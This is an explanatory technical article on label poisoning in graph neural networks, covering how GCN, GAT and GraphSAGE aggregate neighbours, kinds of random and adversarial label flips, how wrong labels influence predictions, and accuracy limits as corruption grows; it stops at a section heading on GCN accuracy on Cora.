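# Defences against label poisoning in graph neural networks: robust aggregation compared with GCN and GAT as corruption grows

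## Graph neural networks and wrong training labels

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. For example, the nodes might be research papers and the edges citations. The most studied task for GNNs is node classification, in which the model learns from a few nodes with known classes, or labels, and then assigns every node to one of a fixed set of classes. Some training labels may be wrong, either by mistake or because an attacker changed them to spoil the predictions, which is called label poisoning. The two standard networks, the graph convolutional network (GCN) and the graph attention network (GAT), have no built-in protection against wrong labels. Researchers have proposed alternatives that combine or sample a node's neighbours differently, repair the labels, or train on deliberate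 errors. Whether any of these stays more accurate than GCN and GAT depends on how many labels are wrong and how they came to be wrong.

### Node classification with few labels

A graph has a node set $V$ and an edge set $E$. Each node $i$ has a feature vector $x_i$ (for a paper, usually a record of which dictionary words occur in it) and one true class $y_i$ out of $C$. Only a small subset $V_L$ of the nodes has training labels. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced GCN and used 20 labelled nodes per class, a set-up that much later work copies. This gives 140 training labels for Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes. Pubmed has 19,717 papers in three classes but only 60 training labels, so one wrong label gives a corruption rate (the share of training labels that are wrong) of 1.7%.

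A further 1,000 nodes form the test set, and their labels are used only to score the finished model. The experimenter uses another 500 labelled nodes, the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. From the start, the network's input contains the features and edges of all nodes, including the test nodes.

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the labelled nodes,

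$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in V_L}\ln p_i(\tilde y_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the label on record for node $i$ and $p_i(c)$ is the network's predicted probability that node $i$ belongs to class $c$. The loss falls as the probability of the recorded label rises, whether that label is right or wrong. Labels enter the standard networks nowhere else. They are not part of the input, so a wrong label does its harm through the weights that training produces.

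### Message passing in GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE

An ordinary classifier would predict a paper's field from its words alone. A GNN also uses the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. Each layer of the network keeps one vector $h_i$ per node, starting from the features $x_i$, and updates it in two steps. In the notation of Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, layer $l$ computes

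$$a_i^{(l)}=\text{Aggregate}\big(\{h_j^{(l-1)}: j\in N(i)\}\big),\qquad h_i^{(l)}=\text{Combine}\big(h_i^{(l-1)},a_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$. Aggregation turns the neighbours' vectors into one vector; the combine step merges that with the node's own. The general name for this scheme is message passing, and *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) describes at least eight earlier models in these terms. After two layers a node's vector depends on everything up to two links away. A final softmax function turns the last vector into class probabilities that sum to one.

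GCN does both steps at once, by treating each node as one of its own neighbours:

$$h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\;W h_j\Big),\qquad \tilde d_i=1+\deg(i).$$

Here $\deg(i)$ is the number of edges at node $i$, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The fraction in front of $W h_j$ depends only on the node degrees. For example, if a node has three neighbours, then $\tilde d_i=4$ and its own vector gets weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other link has $\tilde d_j=2$ and gets about 0.35, while a neighbour with 15 links gets 0.125. Well-connected nodes therefore count for less in each sum, although they appear in many more sums. If every node had the same degree, the rule would be a plain average over the node and its neighbours, which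 is how Bissessur and colleagues write it for simplicity.

GAT replaces the fixed fractions with learned ones. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, first compute a score for each linked pair, and then normalise the scores around each node:

$$e_{ij}=\text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[W h_i\,\|\,W h_j]\big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\exp(e_{ik})},\qquad h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\alpha_{ij}W h_j\Big).$$

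The double bar joins two vectors end to end, $\mathbf{a}$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, here 0.2. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ around a node sum to one. In practice the layer runs several of these computations ("heads") in parallel, each with its own parameters, and joins the results, or averages them in the last layer.

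GAT can give an unhelpful neighbour less weight, but this doesn't guarantee that it resists bad data better than GCN. The exponential in its attention formula is always positive, so a neighbour's weight can shrink but never reach zero. Both $\mathbf{a}$ and $W$ are also learned from the recorded labels, so wrong labels can distort the attention weights themselves. GCN's neighbour weights don't have this problem because they depend only on the graph.

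A third network, GraphSAGE, keeps the node apart from its neighbours. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, aggregate the neighbours first, for example by their mean, then join the result to the node's own vector and multiply by one wide matrix. Splitting that matrix into its two halves shows what this amounts to:

$$h_i'=\sigma\big(W_{\text{self}}\,h_i+W_{\text{nbr}}\cdot\text{Mean}\{h_j: j\in N(i)\}\big).$$

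The layer then rescales each vector to length one. With two matrices, training can make $W_{\text{nbr}}$ small so that the layer relies mostly on the node's own features, or do the reverse. GCN can't learn this balance because it multiplies every vector by the same $W$ and sets their weights from the node degrees. GAT can partly adjust the balance by raising a node's attention to itself, but it still passes all vectors through one matrix.

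GraphSAGE can also use a random sample of neighbours instead of all of them, with a fixed sample size and a fresh draw at each layer. Hamilton and colleagues set the sample sizes to 25 and 10 in a two-layer network. They sampled to bound the memory and time that each training batch needs on large graphs, not to protect against wrong labels. Sampling is optional, and a GraphSAGE layer over the full neighbourhood still has the separate weights. Some defences also replace the mean aggregator with a median or a medoid.

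### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps only if the neighbours carry information about the node's class. The usual measure is the edge homophily ratio, which Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, define as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h=\frac{|\{(u,v)\in E: y_u=y_v\}|}{|E|}.$$

Values near 1 mean strong homophily. Citation networks are the standard example, since papers mostly cite work in their own area. Values near 0 mean heterophily. On a dating network, most people link to the opposite gender, and in an online market, fraudsters link to accomplices more than to other fraudsters.

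The ratio is awkward to compare between datasets. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, point out that if every node had exactly one neighbour in each class, $h$ would equal $1/C$. That is 0.33 with three classes and 0.14 with seven, for graphs that equally lack homophily. They recommend an adjusted version that subtracts the level expected by chance:

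$$h_{\text{adj}}=\frac{h-\sum_{k}\bar p(k)^2}{1-\sum_{k}\bar p(k)^2},$$

where $\bar p(k)$ is the share of all edge endpoints that belong to class $k$. They also caution against equating heterophily with useless neighbours. If nodes of class A link only to class B and vice versa, $h$ is zero, yet a neighbour's class gives the node's class away completely.

Homophily affects ordinary accuracy and also helps reveal label errors. In a homophilous graph, a training label that disagrees with most of the labels around it is suspicious. Several defences rely on this, but such disagreement is normal in a heterophilous graph.

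### Where wrong labels come from

Most wrong labels are accidents of cheap labelling. Crowd work is the best-measured source. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. About 18% of single labels were wrong, or 9% after a majority vote of three workers. On social networks, labels often come from what users enter about themselves, as *NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes. Automatic labelling by hand-written rules or another model is cheaper still. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023) tested language models of that year as annotators, and about 67% of their labels matched the true class on Cora, compared with about 93% on Pubmed. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*,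 Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) cite reported error rates from 8.0% to 38.5% across real datasets. They also list tampering, where someone who has access to the labels or influences how they are produced flips some on purpose.

### Kinds of label error

Experiments rarely use naturally wrong labels, because the true labels needed to measure accuracy are unknown. Researchers instead start from a clean dataset and change some of its labels according to a rule. For random errors, the rule is usually a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a node of true class $i$ carries the label $j$.

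Under uniform flips (also "symmetric noise") with corruption rate $\eta$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise becomes any of the other classes with equal probability, so that $T_{ii}=1-\eta$ and $T_{ij}=\eta/(C-1)$. Under pair flips, each class has one fixed partner that takes all the errors. Usually the partner is the next class in the list, with the last wrapping round to the first, as in the matrices of *Co-teaching* (2018). With three classes and $\eta=0.3$,

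$$T_{\text{uniform}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.15&0.15\\0.15&0.70&0.15\\0.15&0.15&0.70\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{pair}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.30&0\\0&0.70&0.30\\0.30&0&0.70\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose each class has 20 training nodes, as in Pubmed, and 30% of the labels are flipped. Among the nodes labelled A, uniform flips leave on average 14 that truly belong to A, three from B and three from C, while pair flips leave 14 from A and six from C. Under uniform flips, the true class remains the most likely label as long as $1-\eta>\eta/(C-1)$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate and $C$ is the number of classes. This puts the limit at $\eta=(C-1)/C$, which is 67% with three classes and 86% with seven. Under pair flips the limit is 50% for any number of classes, and beyond it the partner class has the majority. With only 20 labels per class, chance can make a wrong class the most common well before either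 limit.

The same stated corruption rate can produce different numbers of wrong labels. Some experimenters let the replacement label match the true class, so a nominal 30% with three classes makes only 20% of the labels wrong. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives both this convention and the one that always picks a different class. Experimenters can also either corrupt an exact number of nodes or corrupt each label independently. Wang and colleagues do the latter, so 60 labels at 30% yield 18 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

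Both matrices ignore the individual node, although real errors depend on it. Instance-dependent noise lets the probability vary with the node: $T_{ij}(x)=P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i,x)$, where $x$ can include the node's features, its text or its position in the graph. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds several versions. In one, a node surrounded by another class is more likely to receive that class as its label; in another, a node is more likely to be mislabelled if its features are close to another class's average. The paper also uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a labeller. It placed a book called *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" when the correct category was "World", a mistake a human might also make. *EDN* (2025) makes errors depend on edges instead. Each "noisy" edge counts towards changing the labels of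 both nodes it connects, so linked nodes tend to be mislabelled together.

Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, find that the reliability of language-model labels varies sharply between clusters of similar nodes, even within one class. A class with an average error rate of 20% may contain a cluster where most labels are wrong, and the majority label in that cluster is not a reliable indication of the true one.

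Unlike random flips, adversarial flips can't be described by a transition matrix. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ may change at most $\varepsilon|V_L|$ training labels (14 on Cora at 10%), and chooses the nodes and their new labels to maximise test error, at least approximately. Uniform flips could produce any particular set of 14 changes by chance, but the attacker can search for the most damaging set. A result for random flips at 10% therefore describes a typical case, and a defence that does well there can still fail against adversarial flips at the same rate, which are near the worst case.

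### Clean and robust accuracy

Bissessur and colleagues score defences by clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the test accuracy of a model trained on correct labels, and robust accuracy is the test accuracy of the same kind of model trained on corrupted labels. The test labels are correct in both cases, so a low robust accuracy reflects damage to the model.

Comparing a defence with GCN and GAT requires each model's accuracy under label corruption and its drop from its own clean accuracy, with the same training nodes and the same flipped labels for all models. Suppose GCN scores 82% on clean labels and 68% at some corruption rate, while a proposed defence scores 85% and 71%. The defence leads by three points in both cases and both models lose 14 points, so it is a better classifier but no more resistant to wrong labels. A small drop is not enough either, since a model that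 predicts the same class for every node has a drop of zero. A second defence that scores 70% and 67% loses only three points, but GCN is still the better choice at that corruption rate.

The validation labels need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues corrupt them along with the training labels and keep only the test set clean. Correct validation labels give every method a reliable signal for when to stop training and which settings to keep, which would be unavailable to someone whose labels all come from the same unreliable source.

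## How one wrong label changes predictions at other nodes

A two-layer GCN, in the form that Kipf and Welling trained, computes the class probabilities of all nodes at once:

$$P=\text{softmax}\big(S\,\text{ReLU}(S X W_0)\,W_1\big).$$

Here $X$ holds one row of features per node, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $S$ contains the fixed neighbour weights $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$ for linked nodes and for each node with itself, and zeros elsewhere. Labels appear in neither this formula nor the attention weights that Veličković and colleagues use in place of $S$, so flipping a label changes no messages until a training step updates the learned weights.

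Suppose someone has labelled a paper on genetic algorithms as "neural networks". To lower the loss on this paper, training strengthens the connection between its words, such as "crossover", and the class "neural networks". Aggregation combines the paper's features with those of the papers it cites, so training does the same for words that occur only in the cited papers. All nodes share the weights, so any other paper with similar words, in its own text or in its neighbourhood, gets a higher score for "neural networks".

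### Corrupted labels and corrupted messages

A wrong label affects predictions only by changing the weights during training, so it has no effect on a network whose weights are frozen. Because all nodes share the weights, it can change the prediction for a paper that has no path to the mislabelled one. A corrupted feature vector can change predictions even when the weights were trained on clean data and then frozen. If someone replaces a paper's words with random ones, its neighbours receive the bad vector in the first layer, and their neighbours receive its effects in the second. In a two-layer network with frozen weights, the effect reaches papers up to two links away.

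Robust aggregation combines neighbours' vectors by a median, a trimmed average or a similar rule, which limits the effect of a minority of vectors that lie far from the rest. A wrong label does not change the node's feature vector, so it creates no outlier for the first layer to remove. The label does distort the weights learned in training, but the same weights apply to every node, so the mislabelled node need not stand out in the second layer either. If robust aggregation helps against wrong labels, it must do so by changing how training turns labels into weights and how those weights affect other nodes.

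### Label propagation

In an older family of methods, label propagation, the labels themselves do travel along the edges. In the version that Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, introduced, each node repeatedly updates its class scores:

$$F_{k+1}=\alpha S F_k+(1-\alpha)Y.$$

$Y$ has one row per node, with a 1 in the column of the recorded class if the node has a label and zeros otherwise. In each round, every node takes a weighted sum of its neighbours' scores, and labelled nodes also add part of their own label. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the neighbours' scores relative to the label. The scores converge to $(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}Y$. The method uses no features or learned weights, so a wrong label can only affect nodes that it can reach along edges.

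*A Unifying Generative Model for Graph Learning Algorithms* (Jia and Benson, 2021) compares the aims of label propagation and GNNs. Label propagation computes scores that stay close to the known labels and change little across an edge. A GNN is trained to reproduce the known labels from the features around each node. If all nodes had the same features, the GNN would have nothing to learn from, but label propagation would still work.

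The two methods nevertheless use the same paths. Wang and Leskovec (2020), in *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation*, asked how much the output at node $a$ changes when the starting value at node $b$ changes slightly. In label propagation that starting value is $b$'s label, and in GCN it is $b$'s features. For a GCN that takes plain averages over neighbours, they proved that in expectation

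$$\text{label influence after } k \text{ rounds}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta^{\,j}\times\text{feature influence after } j \text{ layers},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of nodes without labels and the feature influences on each node sum to one. On Cora with 140 labels, $\beta$ is 0.95, so the discount is slight. Nodes whose features count heavily at $a$ in a GCN are thus also the ones whose labels count heavily there in label propagation. The theorem does not cover the effect of a label inside a GCN, which depends on training.

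### The influence matrix of a linear GCN

Training becomes easy to follow once the ReLU is gone. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the network reduces to the model in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019): smooth the features over the graph once, giving $\hat X=S^2X$, and train a linear classifier on the result. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, also replace the cross-entropy loss with ridge regression, which fits the label matrix by least squares and penalises large weights:

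$$\min_W\ \|\hat X_L W-Y_L\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2 .$$

The subscript $L$ selects the rows of the labelled nodes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution,

$$W=(\hat X_L^{\top}\hat X_L+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat X_L^{\top}\,Y_L .$$

Multiplying by the smoothed features of the test nodes, marked $U$, gives their class scores:

$$F_U=\underbrace{\hat X_U(\hat X_L^{\top}\hat X_L+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat X_L^{\top}}_{Q}\;Y_L .$$

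The influence matrix $Q$ has one row per test node and one column per labelled node. It depends on the features, the graph, $\lambda$ and the choice of labelled nodes, but not on the classes recorded for them. The model predicts the class with the highest score in each row of $F_U$.

Flipping the label of node $l$ from class $a$ to class $b$ moves a single 1 in $Y_L$ from one column to another. At test node $i$, the score for $a$ falls by $Q_{il}$, the score for $b$ rises by $Q_{il}$, and all other scores stay the same, so the lead of $a$ over $b$ shrinks by $2Q_{il}$. The effects of several flips on the scores add up, which is why Lingam and colleagues could build attacks on this model. The effects on accuracy do not add up, because a prediction changes only when another class overtakes the leading one, so one flip may change no predictions and the next may change dozens.

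An equivalent form of $Q$ makes the role of the graph visible:

$$Q=K_{UL}(K_{LL}+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad K=\hat X\hat X^{\top}=S^2XX^{\top}S^2 .$$

Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of two nodes' smoothed features, so a labelled node tends to have a large influence on test nodes whose smoothed features resemble its own. The inverse corrects for labelled nodes that resemble one another. It can also make some entries of $Q$ negative, and where an entry is negative, a wrong label at $l$ improves the prediction at the test node.

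If the features only identified each node, $XX^{\top}$ would be the identity matrix and $K$ would equal $S^4$. The entries of $S^4$ are zero for any two nodes more than four links apart, because smoothing spreads each node's features over two links. With real features, $K$ also has nonzero entries for nodes that contain the same words but have no path between them.

### Concentrated and spread influence

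In a small example, a test node of class A draws all its influence from three labelled nodes, also of class A, with entries 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in $Q$. With correct labels, A scores 1 and B scores 0. If the first label flips to B, the two classes tie at 0.5. A second test node draws one third of its influence from each of the same three nodes. If any one of the three labels flips, A still leads there by 0.67 to 0.33.

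| Labels flipped from A to B | A and B scores, influence 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | A and B scores, equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| First | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Second | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Third | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| First and second | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Second and third | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 |

A prediction is therefore fragile when a few labelled nodes hold most of the influence on it. If the influences are positive, sum to one and all come from nodes of the true class, the prediction does not change as long as the flipped nodes hold less than half of the total. One flip can be enough to change it when influence is concentrated, but with $n$ equal influences it takes at least $n/2$ flips. Flips also do more harm when they go to the same class. If three nodes of class A have equal influence, two flips to B change the prediction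 to B, while one flip to B and one to C leave a three-way tie. This is one reason pair flips, which give all mislabelled nodes of a class the same wrong label, do more damage than uniform flips at the same corruption rate.

Spreading the influence also helps against random errors. Suppose each label flips from A to B independently with probability 30%. A test node that relies on one labelled node is then wrong 30% of the time. With three equal influences, at least two labels have to flip to make the prediction wrong, which happens 22% of the time. With eleven equal influences, the error rate falls to 8%. The node with influences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is wrong in 15% of cases and tied in another 21%. Spreading the influence makes predictions worse when more than half the labels are expected to be wrong. At a flip probability of 60%, relying equally on three labels instead of one raises the error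 rate from 60% to 65%.

Changing the aggregation rule changes the smoothing step, and therefore how much each label influences predictions at other nodes. If every node has $d$ neighbours, GCN gives each neighbour a weight of $1/(d+1)$, so each has less influence as $d$ grows. GAT can even out these weights or shift them onto a few neighbours, and because it learns them, flipping one label can also change the influence of all the others. If a GraphSAGE layer relies mainly on a node's own features, the node's prediction is influenced mainly by labelled nodes with similar words, wherever they are in the graph. A medoid passes on a single neighbour's vector, so it may concentrate influence that an average would spread across several neighbours.

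### Influence in trained networks

A real GCN has a ReLU between its layers, and its final scores have no exact formula like the one above. There is still a formula for each training step. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Neural Networks Learn*, derive it for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, with a squared loss. For a single class, the score at test node $u$ changes according to

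$$f_{t+1}(u)=f_t(u)+\gamma\sum_{l\in V_L}\Theta_t(l,u)\,\big(\tilde y_l-f_t(l)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\tilde y_l$ is 1 if node $l$ carries that class as its label and 0 if not. The factor $\Theta_t(l,u)$, known as the neural tangent kernel, is large when the weight changes that raise the score at $l$ also raise it at $u$. The bracket is the error at $l$, measured against its recorded label. While the network still predicts the true class of a mislabelled node, this error is large and pushes the scores at related nodes in the wrong direction. The push fades only as the network starts to fit the wrong label.

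In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel stays constant during training, and each layer multiplies it by the graph's adjacency matrix on both sides, just as $S^2$ appears on both sides of $XX^{\top}$ above. Yang and colleagues also measured the kernel of GCNs of ordinary width, and on synthetic graphs it stayed closely aligned with the edges whether homophily was high or low. Training errors therefore spread mostly to nodes of the same class in a homophilous graph, and often to nodes of other classes in a heterophilous one.

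Replacing the kernel with a power of the adjacency matrix removes the features and the weights, leaving only errors passing along edges. On Arxiv, a large citation network, this procedure reached 70.1% test accuracy, compared with 71.7% for a GNN. On Products, a network of goods that people buy together, it reached 78.3%, compared with 75.6% for a GNN. Passing label errors along edges is therefore enough to match much of a trained GNN's accuracy on these graphs.

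The linear model is an approximation, because in networks of ordinary width the kernel changes during training. Yang and colleagues, who trained on correct labels, found that it moves towards linking nodes of the same class. With wrong labels, the kernel would presumably adapt to the errors too, so one flip could change the influence of other labels even in GCN.

Later work estimates influence directly in a trained network. Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, use influence functions, which predict the effect of a change in the training data without training again. Applied to a flip at node $l$ from $y$ to $\tilde y$, their formula for a replaced training point gives an estimated change in the loss at another node $v$ of

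$$\Delta L(v)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(v)^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(l,y)-\nabla L(l,\tilde y)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training nodes, $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. As in the linear model, the effect depends on how closely the weight changes at one node match those at the other. To check such estimates, Kumar and Hemachandra removed single training nodes, retrained the network and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.86 across runs, and about 0.76 when they removed large groups. These correlations are high enough to rank training nodes by influence, but not to predict each effect exactly. The test removed nodes along with their edges, which is a bigger intervention than flipping a label.

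An estimate that needs less computation uses only the graph. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) measures the influence of training nodes on a test node by personalised PageRank, the share of time that a random walk spends at each node when it keeps jumping back to the test node. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction*, use the same measure to find suspicious labels. Their matrix has the same form as the end result of label propagation, $(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}$, where $1-\alpha$ is the probability of a jump. Because this matrix ignores features, they add a second one that links labelled nodes with similar learned vectors.

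### Spread on sparse and dense graphs

In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how far the damage spreads in a plain GCN. They flipped 30% of the labels uniformly and grouped the unlabelled nodes by their neighbours. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent over ten runs, with standard deviations, on Cora and on Amazon-Photo, a denser network of products that people buy together.

| Unlabelled nodes | Cora (3.9 links per node) | Amazon-Photo (31.1 links per node) |
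|---|---|---|
| Beside a correctly labelled node | 80.8 ± 3.0 | 92.2 ± 2.4 |
| No labelled neighbour | 72.0 ± 3.4 | 89.8 ± 2.8 |
| Beside a wrongly labelled node | 51.6 ± 6.5 | 87.0 ± 4.7 |

On Cora, accuracy is 29 percentage points lower for nodes beside a wrong label than for nodes beside a correct one, and 20 points lower than for nodes with no labelled neighbour. On Amazon-Photo, the gap between nodes beside wrong and correct labels is only five points, about as large as the variation between runs.

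Uniform flips pick labels at random, so they cause most of the gap between nodes with correctly labelled neighbours and nodes with mislabelled ones. The middle row is harder to interpret because nodes without a labelled neighbour tend to have fewer links.

Density reduces the damage in two ways. First, each neighbour has less weight. If every node had the average number of links, one neighbour would make up about 20% of a GCN average on Cora and 3% on Amazon-Photo. Second, each node has more labelled neighbours. With 5% of nodes labelled, as in the usual Cora set-up, a node with 3.9 neighbours has on average 0.2 labelled ones, and a node with 31 has 1.6. A Cora node beside a wrong label therefore seldom has a correctly labelled neighbour as well. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, and some defences add edges to dilute influence this way. The two datasets also differ in their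 features and in how the benchmark chose the training nodes, so density may not explain the whole difference.

In the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues also measured how often a trained GCN reproduces the wrong labels of mislabelled training nodes, and the results support the explanation. At 50% uniform flips, GCN reproduced 76% of the wrong labels on Cora and 96% on Citeseer, both sparse citation networks. The rate was lower on two denser graphs, at 22% on Amazon-Computers (36 links per node) and 33% on BlogCatalog, a social network (66 links per node). This is probably because neighbours in a dense graph have very similar smoothed features, so the network can't fit one wrong label without increasing its loss on nearby nodes with correct labels.

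Under pair flips at the same rate, the figures rise to 70% on Amazon-Computers and 72% on BlogCatalog. Half of each class has the same wrong label, so a dense neighbourhood no longer has a correct majority.

Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, separate the average effect of random flips from the effect of chance. They look at the share of each class among the labels around a node. Under uniform flips, the expected gap between any two classes shrinks by the factor

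$$1-\frac{\eta\,C}{C-1},$$

which is 0.65 for seven classes at a corruption rate of 30%. A class that leads by 60 points among the true labels leads by 39 on average among the recorded ones.

The factor is the same for sparse and dense graphs, but chance matters much more in a small neighbourhood. If all $d$ neighbours have labels and each label is flipped with probability $\eta$, the share of wrong ones has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)/d}$. At 30% flips this is 23 percentage points with 3.9 neighbours and 8 with 31. Kumar and Hemachandra also prove a bound on how far chance can move the entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels around a node are, and one term of the bound shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. The bound is too loose to be useful on a graph like Cora, because at 95% confidence and 3.9 neighbours it allows a deviation of about 2.5, while the entropy of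 seven classes cannot exceed 1.95.

Direct neighbours of mislabelled nodes account for only a small part of the total accuracy loss on Cora. With the usual 140 training nodes and 3.9 links each, at most about 550 unlabelled nodes have a labelled neighbour, and at 30% flips roughly 165 of them have a wrongly labelled one. A 29-point loss at those 165 nodes adds about 48 errors, or 1.9% of the 2,568 unlabelled nodes. In the same benchmark, GCN's overall accuracy on Cora fell by 9.6 points at this corruption rate. By this rough estimate, about four fifths of the loss occurs at nodes with no mislabelled neighbour, so a defence that protected only direct neighbours would leave most of it in place. Wrong labels affect these other nodes over longer paths and through the shared weights.

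## GCN and GAT as random label errors increase

A standard network can still learn the right classes despite random label errors if it has enough labels and the corruption rate stays below a fixed limit. This limit is 86% for uniform flips with seven classes and 50% for pair flips. With the about 20 labels per class that benchmarks often provide, GCN and GAT lose accuracy at corruption rates well below these limits.

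### Limits with unlimited labels

Consider all nodes that have the same features and the same surroundings, and let $p_c$ be the share of them whose true class is $c$. With unlimited labels, minimising the cross-entropy loss makes a sufficiently flexible network output the share of each recorded label in this group. Under uniform flips, that share is

$$\tilde p_c=\Big(1-\frac{\eta C}{C-1}\Big)p_c+\frac{\eta}{C-1}.$$

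The formula is the same for every class, so the class with the largest true share also has the largest recorded share as long as the factor multiplying $p_c$ is positive, which is true when $\eta<(C-1)/C$.

Under pair flips, each class $c$ loses a share $\eta$ of its labels to its partner and gains the errors of the class before it in the list:

$$\tilde p_c=(1-\eta)\,p_c+\eta\,p_{c-1}.$$

Kumar and Hemachandra derive both formulas for the expected mix of labels around a node. If every node in the group belongs to class A, A remains the most common label until $\eta=1/2$. In a mixed group, A loses its lead at a lower error rate. Suppose 60% of the nodes belong to A and 40% to B, and mislabelled A nodes are recorded as B. At 30% pair flips, 42% of the recorded labels are A (0.7 × 0.6) and 46% are B (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). The network would then predict B for the whole group, however many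 labels were available.

More generally, if there are three or more classes and a share $p$ of the group belongs to A and the rest to B, B overtakes A at $\eta=(2p-1)/(3p-1)$. This is 43% for $p=0.8$ and 25% for $p=0.6$. The 50% limit therefore applies only to nodes whose class is unambiguous, whereas the limit for uniform flips is the same for all nodes.

### Why accuracy falls earlier with few labels

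With few labels, chance can put the wrong class in the lead much earlier, as in the example of three equal influences. With five equally influential nodes of the same true class, independent flips and only one possible wrong class, the majority is right if at least three labels are right, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(1-\eta)^k\eta^{5-k}.$$

The probability that the majority label is correct is 84% at $\eta=0.3$, 68% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.5. The calculation applies to two-class problems and to pair flips with any number of classes, because under pair flips a node of class A can only be labelled A or B. With seven classes and uniform flips, the wrong labels are spread over six classes, so the true label is often the most common without having a majority. The table compares these cases, with ties broken at random.

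| Corruption rate | Five labels, one possible wrong class | 21 labels, one possible wrong class | Five labels, six possible wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| 30% | 84% | 97% | 94% |
| 40% | 68% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Accuracy falls faster as the errors increase. With five labels and one possible wrong class, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% lowers accuracy by five points, and raising it from 30% to 40% lowers it by 16. Using 21 labels instead of five delays the fall but makes no difference at a 50% error rate.

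*How Does Label Noise Affect the Learning Curves of Graph Neural Networks?* (Markov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, takes from Natarajan and colleagues (2013) a well-known rule for how many extra labels would make up for the errors. If each label is flipped with probability $\eta$, reaching a given accuracy takes $(1-2\eta)^{-2}$ times as many labels. When the two classes are coded as +1 and −1, flips reduce the expected average of $n$ labels of nodes whose true class is +1 from 1 to $1-2\eta$. Random variation in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so keeping the expected value equally large relative to the variation takes $(1-2\eta)^{-2}$ times as many labels. The factor is 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%, and it becomes infinite at 50%.

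The rule assumes two classes with the same flip rate and independent training examples. Graph nodes violate the independence assumption because linked nodes share much of their smoothed features. The rule also comes from an upper bound on the error, so it describes how the number of labels needed grows, not the exact number. For more than two classes under uniform flips, a rough equivalent replaces $1-2\eta$ with $1-\eta C/(C-1)$. With Cora's seven classes, the number of labels needed then grows by a factor of about 2.4 at 30% flips and 5.8 at 50%.

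### How GCN's accuracy falls on Cora

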